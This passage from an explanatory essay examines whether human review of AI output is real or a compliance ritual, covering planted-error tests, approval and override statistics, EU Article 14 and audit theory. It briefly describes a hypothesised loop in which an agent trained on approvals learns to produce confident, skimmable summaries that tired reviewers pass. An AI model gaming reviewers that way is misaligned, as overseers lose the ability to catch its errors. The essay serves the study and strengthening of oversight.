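| Check the pulse oximeter | 80% | 2% |
| Count needles, instruments and sponges at the end | 100% | 42% |

The gap between 89% and 47% overstates how many steps the staff skipped. They checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but didn't say so. They also counted the instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early to meet the researchers' definition. Both checks still served a purpose, although an early count could miss a sponge used afterwards.

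The records of introductions are much stronger evidence of ritual, because people have to introduce themselves aloud. The nurse recorded introductions in 43 operations, but the video showed them in three. Colleagues who work together every day may have seen no point in giving their names, but the nurse should then have left the box empty.

The nurses may have ticked many boxes as a block, since 31 of the 45 records had ticks for the same 12 of the 15 pre-anaesthesia items. The records also left out some real checks. Staff confirmed the patient's identity aloud in all 45 operations but ticked the box in only 39. The study covers a single operating room, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. Still, an organisation that audited only these records would have learned little about which steps its staff were taking.

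### Checklists for reviewing AI output

Results from surgical checklists may not apply to reviewing AI output. Surgical teams mostly check facts that a colleague can confirm on the spot, such as an allergy or a sponge count, while people reviewing AI output often have to judge whether an argument or diagnosis is right.

In the AI experiments closest to a checklist trial, Bo and colleagues added a reminder to verify the advice, Hossain and colleagues added evidence, and Schlicker and colleagues had people answer first. None gave reviewers a list of steps, so the results can't show whether a checklist would raise the catch rate.

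*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* compared prompts for people using AI to help them write. Participants judged whether the AI's plans and drafts contained errors, and the researchers counted a missed error as over-reliance. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and people given "what if" prompts missed them most often. This difference was small but statistically significant, and it was the only significant difference in over-reliance between groups. The experiment suggests that the wording of a checklist item could matter, but it doesn't show that either prompt works better than none.

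A checkpoint in the workflow may not be enough if reviewers see no need to check. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and relies on people to verify its work. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 participants (35%) reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further checking, and 19 reported low trust. These are survey answers, so they don't show how many participants would have clicked through a checkpoint without reading.

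A trial could randomly assign reviewers to use no checklist, a checklist with boxes to tick, or a checklist that requires an action for each of the same points. Everyone would review the same AI outputs, some with known errors. Researchers would compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct answers it rejected and how long it took. If ticking boxes worked as well as performing the actions, the benefit might come from pausing or from being reminded of the points. If only the actions worked, organisations would have a good reason to replace their tick-boxes with actions.

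### Writing an item that someone can check

Suppose a company's review form contains the box "I have considered the model's uncertainty." A reviewer can tick it after a glance at the confidence scores, and nobody could show that she was wrong to do so. The company could replace it with this:

"Open the source for the claim with the lowest confidence. Copy the passage that bears on the claim, and record whether it supports the claim."

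In an invented example, an AI summarises a supply contract in 12 claims and gives a confidence score for each. The reviewer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim with the lowest confidence | The buyer may cancel with 30 days' notice (58%) |
| Source | Contract, clause 14.2 |
| What the source says | "The buyer may cancel on 90 days' written notice." |
| Result | The source contradicts the claim |

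A colleague can open clause 14.2 and check the entry in less than a minute. The step also gives the reviewer evidence she might not have looked at. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, search results with selected quotations helped raters.

The reviewer could still ask a language model to fill in the form. An invented quotation would be easy to spot, but a real one wouldn't prove that she had read the clause. Even if she had, she could have misunderstood it.

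How well this item works depends on how well the confidence scores separate wrong claims from correct ones. If one of the 12 claims is wrong and the scores don't discriminate at all, checking the lowest-scoring claim finds the error one time in 12. The company could therefore have the reviewer check a second claim, picked at random from the other 11. This would double the chance to one in six and would sometimes catch an error that the AI had stated with high confidence. The company should also specify what happens when a source contradicts a claim. For a contract, the reviewer could check all the remaining claims before anyone relies on the summary.

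## How to tell real review from a compliance ritual

A manager responsible for thousands of reviews a week can't check every entry and will probably rely on summary figures, some of which would look the same if nobody had read anything. A compliance ritual is a procedure that people complete and record but that doesn't change any decisions, so detecting one requires examining the decisions.

### Why approval rates mislead

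The approval rate, the share of requests that reviewers let through, is easy to collect but is weak evidence of careful review. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are safe and 30 are harmful. One reviewer reads them all carefully and refuses only the 30 harmful ones. Another reads none of them but refuses 3% at random so that she looks attentive. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

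| | Blocked by the careful reviewer | Blocked by the reviewer who never reads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmful requests | 27 (90%) | 1 (3%) |
| 970 safe requests | 5 (0.5%) | 29 (3%) |

Both reviewers approve about 97% of the requests. The first row of the table gives their catch rates, and the second gives their false-block rates, the share of safe requests that each reviewer stops.

A reviewer who doesn't read the requests will block harmful and safe ones at about the same rate, whether she refuses 3% of requests, all of them or none. Subtracting the false-block rate from the catch rate therefore gives a rough measure of how well a reviewer tells harmful requests from safe ones. The careful reviewer scores 89.5 points, and the one who doesn't read the requests scores zero. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to approve every action scored about 54 points. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment,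 the score rose from 37 points with a short description to 62 with the fullest and best-arranged prompt.

Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts, they scored about 11 points overall and only 2 after 50 or more prompts. These scores are rough estimates because the users were different people working on real projects.

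Approvals can mislead developers too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a company treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains its agent on them. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, and reviewers have even less to catch their attention. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

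Ordinary records don't show what share of harmful requests reviewers catch, because a harmful request that a reviewer missed looks the same as a safe one that was approved. A second reviewer could recheck a random sample, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, she would have to read about 30,000 requests to find 30 harmful ones.

### Planted errors at the airport

A manager can avoid that search by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports in many countries do this under a system called threat image projection. Security officers, known as screeners, look at X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how the system works:

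1. The software selects an X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, from a library.
2. It inserts the gun into the image of a real passenger's bag and adjusts the colour and brightness to fit the objects around it.
3. The screener inspects the image as usual and decides whether it contains a threat.
4. The software records her response and gives her feedback.
5. The airport divides the number of inserted threats she found by the number she saw. This is her hit rate, or her catch rate for fictional threats.

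Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work. Earlier studies found average hit rates of about 80% to 90%, and the rate was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. These rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but screeners have trained for this one task, know what they are looking for and expect tests.

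The airport's records also show how hard each fictional threat is to find. Each item appeared an average of 376 times over a year, and Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated the share of those appearances that screeners missed. A company that plants errors in AI output also needs to know how often reviewers miss each one, or a reviewer who happens to get the hardest errors will look careless.

Planting threats probably changes how screeners behave as well as measuring it. When threats are rare, people miss more of them because they become readier to judge a bag harmless. Planted threats make finds more common, and the feedback tells screeners how well they are doing, which they would otherwise seldom learn. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that this could improve detection, though their study didn't test it. If screeners become readier to report a threat, they may also stop more harmless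 bags, so an airport should track the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

The measured rate therefore applies to people who expect planted threats. This is fine if the planting is permanent and a real bomb looks like a planted one, since the screener will be equally alert to both. But if a company plants errors for two weeks and then stops, its reviewers may not stay as attentive as they were during the test.

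### When the planted cases look planted

Fictional threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's own machines. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They rated 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

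The problems were much more common when the software inserted the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Among the bags, they were less common where the threat was harder to spot, for instance because other objects covered it. The least realistic images may therefore have been among the easiest, in which case a screener's hit rate would overstate her ability to find a real, well-hidden weapon.

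Screeners at work may notice fewer of these flaws than the raters, who knew that every image contained a fictional threat and had spent an hour learning what flaws to look for. The researchers first asked whether each image looked artificial in general, and the raters said yes for only 14%. Still, a screener who learns to look for a misplaced shadow could get a high hit rate without getting better at finding bombs.

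Anthropic's experiment was a planted-error test with one harmless error per person. Planted errors that could cause harm need more care. If a hospital plants a wrong dose in an AI-written summary, the software must remove it before anyone treats the patient, whether or not the reviewer notices it.

The planted errors should also include some that reviewers' usual shortcuts would miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A company could plant an action that departs from a sensible plan, or faulty code that passes every test.

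Both managers and reviewers can game the results. A manager who wants a good figure can plant obvious errors. Reviewers can warn one another, learn to recognise the planted errors, or block anything that looks odd, though indiscriminate blocking will show up in the false-block rate. To check whether the planted errors are recognisable, the company can mix them with real errors from past work and ask someone who hasn't seen either to pick out the planted ones. If she does better than chance, reviewers probably can too.

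### How many planted errors are enough

A catch rate based on a few planted errors is very imprecise. For a large sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053, so p is 0.136 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053), or about 0.02. The catch rate is 13.6%, give or take about 2 percentage points. That margin reflects only chance variation, not the differences between paid testers and working developers.

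The figure is also an average across the group. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the result would be the same if about one tester in seven always caught such commands or if every tester caught them about one time in seven. A company could give the dangerous work to the people who are good at it in the first case, but would have to change the prompt or the job in the second.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 97%. To measure a rate near 80% to within 5 points, the company would need about 246 planted errors, or one every working day for a year. A team of 20, with each reviewer getting one a day, would reach that number in less than three weeks, so it makes sense to measure teams first and be cautious about ranking individuals.

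### Overrides and confidence

Many companies already have the records to check whether reviewers override the AI more often when its confidence is lower. If reviewers reject 3% of its answers at both 95% and 55% confidence, they are almost certainly not using the score.

But a steep rise in overrides doesn't prove that anyone is reviewing the answers. In the invented example of 100 AI answers, 16 of the 30 low-confidence answers were wrong. Suppose two reviewers each override 15 of those 30. One reads them and rejects 12 wrong answers and 3 right ones. The other picks 15 at random and rejects about 8 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Both have the same override rate at every level of confidence, so the company also has to check a sample of overrides against the right answers.

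Reviewers could also be responding to the case instead of the score. If hard cases both lower the AI's confidence and make people doubtful, reviewers will override the AI more often when its confidence is low, even if they never look at the score. The company could test this by hiding the score on a random half of cases and seeing whether the pattern changes. Even if reviewers do use the score, they may not benefit from it, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed.

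Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work gets more complex, which could mean that they have started to give in. But disagreement would also fall if the agent had improved. The radiologists who became less likely to reject blood clots flagged by software may have done so for either reason. Planting errors of constant difficulty can help distinguish the two. If overrides fall while reviewers still catch as many planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If reviewers also catch fewer planted errors, they are probably paying less attention.

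### Review time and difficulty

The other test is whether reviewers spend longer on harder cases. Someone who reads four words a second needs 100 seconds for a 400-word summary, so a median review time of 15 seconds shows that she is not reading most of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who take no longer as an agent's actions get more complex, or who speed up while approving as much as before.

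The company needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as the number of files an agent changed. It should also expect experts to be fast. A radiologist may recognise a normal scan in seconds, and a reviewer's speed isn't a problem if they catch the planted errors.

Review time is the easiest of these measures to fake, because a reviewer can open a case and step away. If she knows that the company compares her review times with case difficulty, she can leave the harder cases open longer. *Raising the Stakes* also suggests that extra time doesn't always improve decisions. A company that makes review time a target will mostly get longer pauses, so timing is most useful for deciding where to plant errors or recheck decisions.

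### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI in some products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

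- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The law describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely "automatically" or too much on a system's output. This includes relying automatically on an AI that happens to be right, as well as following wrong advice.

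Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and in the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, warning people about miscalibrated confidence didn't significantly improve results. A company could give reviewers a page on automation bias, a guide to the scores, an override button and a stop button, and the reviewers might still miss most of the errors. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or explicitly require anyone to measure how many they do catch. But regulators and courts could decide that a system isn't open to effective oversight if its reviewers rarely catch errors.

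For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%, but if both rely on the same resemblance in the same blurry picture, the figure could be as high as 20%. The line-up that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit had this weakness. The EU or a member state can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if its law treats the rule as disproportionate.

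None of these duties apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies and procedures for checking compliance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

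### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws: the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. Officials get a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

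Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan democratically. A planted-error test with realistic cases could supply part of the evidence that oversight works.

Green doesn't want agencies simply to remove human reviewers, and he cites the call workers in Allegheny County, who often overrode faulty risk scores. The rules requiring human review are worth keeping for other reasons too. A reviewer with no power to override can't stop any error, and a person who has lost a benefit needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Without a legal duty, some organisations would drop human review to save money, even where it works.

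Much of the disagreement depends on whether a rule requiring human review causes agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly cut off 100 people's benefits each year and a reviewer would catch 14 of those errors. If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, requiring a reviewer spares 14 people a year. If officials buy it only because the reviewer reassures them, the requirement leads to the algorithm wrongly cutting off 86 people a year.

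Let q be the chance that the reviewer's presence tips the decision. Without the rule, the expected number of people harmed is 100 × (1 − q). With it, the number is 86. The rule therefore reduces harm only if q is below the reviewer's catch rate of 14%. This leaves out the mistakes staff would make without the algorithm, which could be more numerous. But it shows that the same rule can help or harm depending on the reviewer's catch rate, so an agency that has never measured that rate can't know which effect its rule has.

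### Audit as ritual

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, described a similar problem well before modern AI. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other fields. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

Power's account helps explain why a ritual can persist even if it catches nothing. An audit can reassure the public, satisfy a regulator and protect managers from blame without improving the work. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work. An auditor of AI oversight might confirm that every decision has a signature and every reviewer has a training certificate. Cigna's denials would have passed the signature check because a doctor signed each one.

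A record is evidence of real review if it would have looked different had the reviewer not checked the work. A signature doesn't meet this test, because a reviewer can sign without reading, though it can still show a patient or a court who was responsible. A reviewer who hadn't read the contract probably couldn't quote a clause that contradicts the AI's summary, and could catch an error planted as a test only by a lucky guess.

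Keeping a record can also change the work. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers critics of his original thesis by modelling the audit trail as a "formative process". If leaving a trail shapes what people do, the effect could be good or bad. A reviewer who must copy a passage from a contract will probably open the contract, but a screener who must meet a hit rate may start looking for badly inserted guns.

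### Proposals for keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work, and so lose the skill and awareness they need when the agent fails. They therefore want developers and employers to take reviewers' mental limits as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they collect more than 20 measures for doing so, most of them from earlier research. They test none of the measures in this position paper, but other researchers have tested some.

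| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Have reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer | Mixed. It reduced over-reliance in some experiments but gave Schlicker and colleagues' participants no overall benefit |
| Ask questions that make reviewers examine their reasons | Promising in *Engaging with AI*, but the phase with questions always came second |
| Run automated checks before human review | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands |
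| Show related actions together for approval | Indirect. Users reject plans far more often than single commands |
| Reward careful review instead of speed | Students accountable for accuracy made fewer errors, but telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference |
| Plant errors, and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining | Airports already send screeners with low hit rates for training. The effect on people who review AI agents is unknown |
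| Track review time and overrides | Useful for spotting a change, but weak evidence of its cause |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when the stakes rise | A new idea from Mitchell and colleagues, not yet tested |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | Also new and not yet tested |

The evidence is also narrow. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight is mostly theory and controlled studies that use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Few researchers have watched people supervise agents on the job.

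Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Airports accept both risks when they take a screener off the job for a low hit rate. A company that only wants to know whether its oversight works could report results by team and keep individual scores out of pay and promotion decisions. That would make it harder to correct a careless reviewer, but it would also reduce the incentive to game the test.

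Planted errors, breaks and rotation have the advantage that they don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgment. To support rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants flew while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were poor at noticing when it failed. Some then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After they handed the task back to the system, they noticed significantly more of its failures.

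In one group, participants took over only if they had been missing failures. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who miss planted errors. A software company could try this by having a developer who approves a planted command write and run the next few commands herself.
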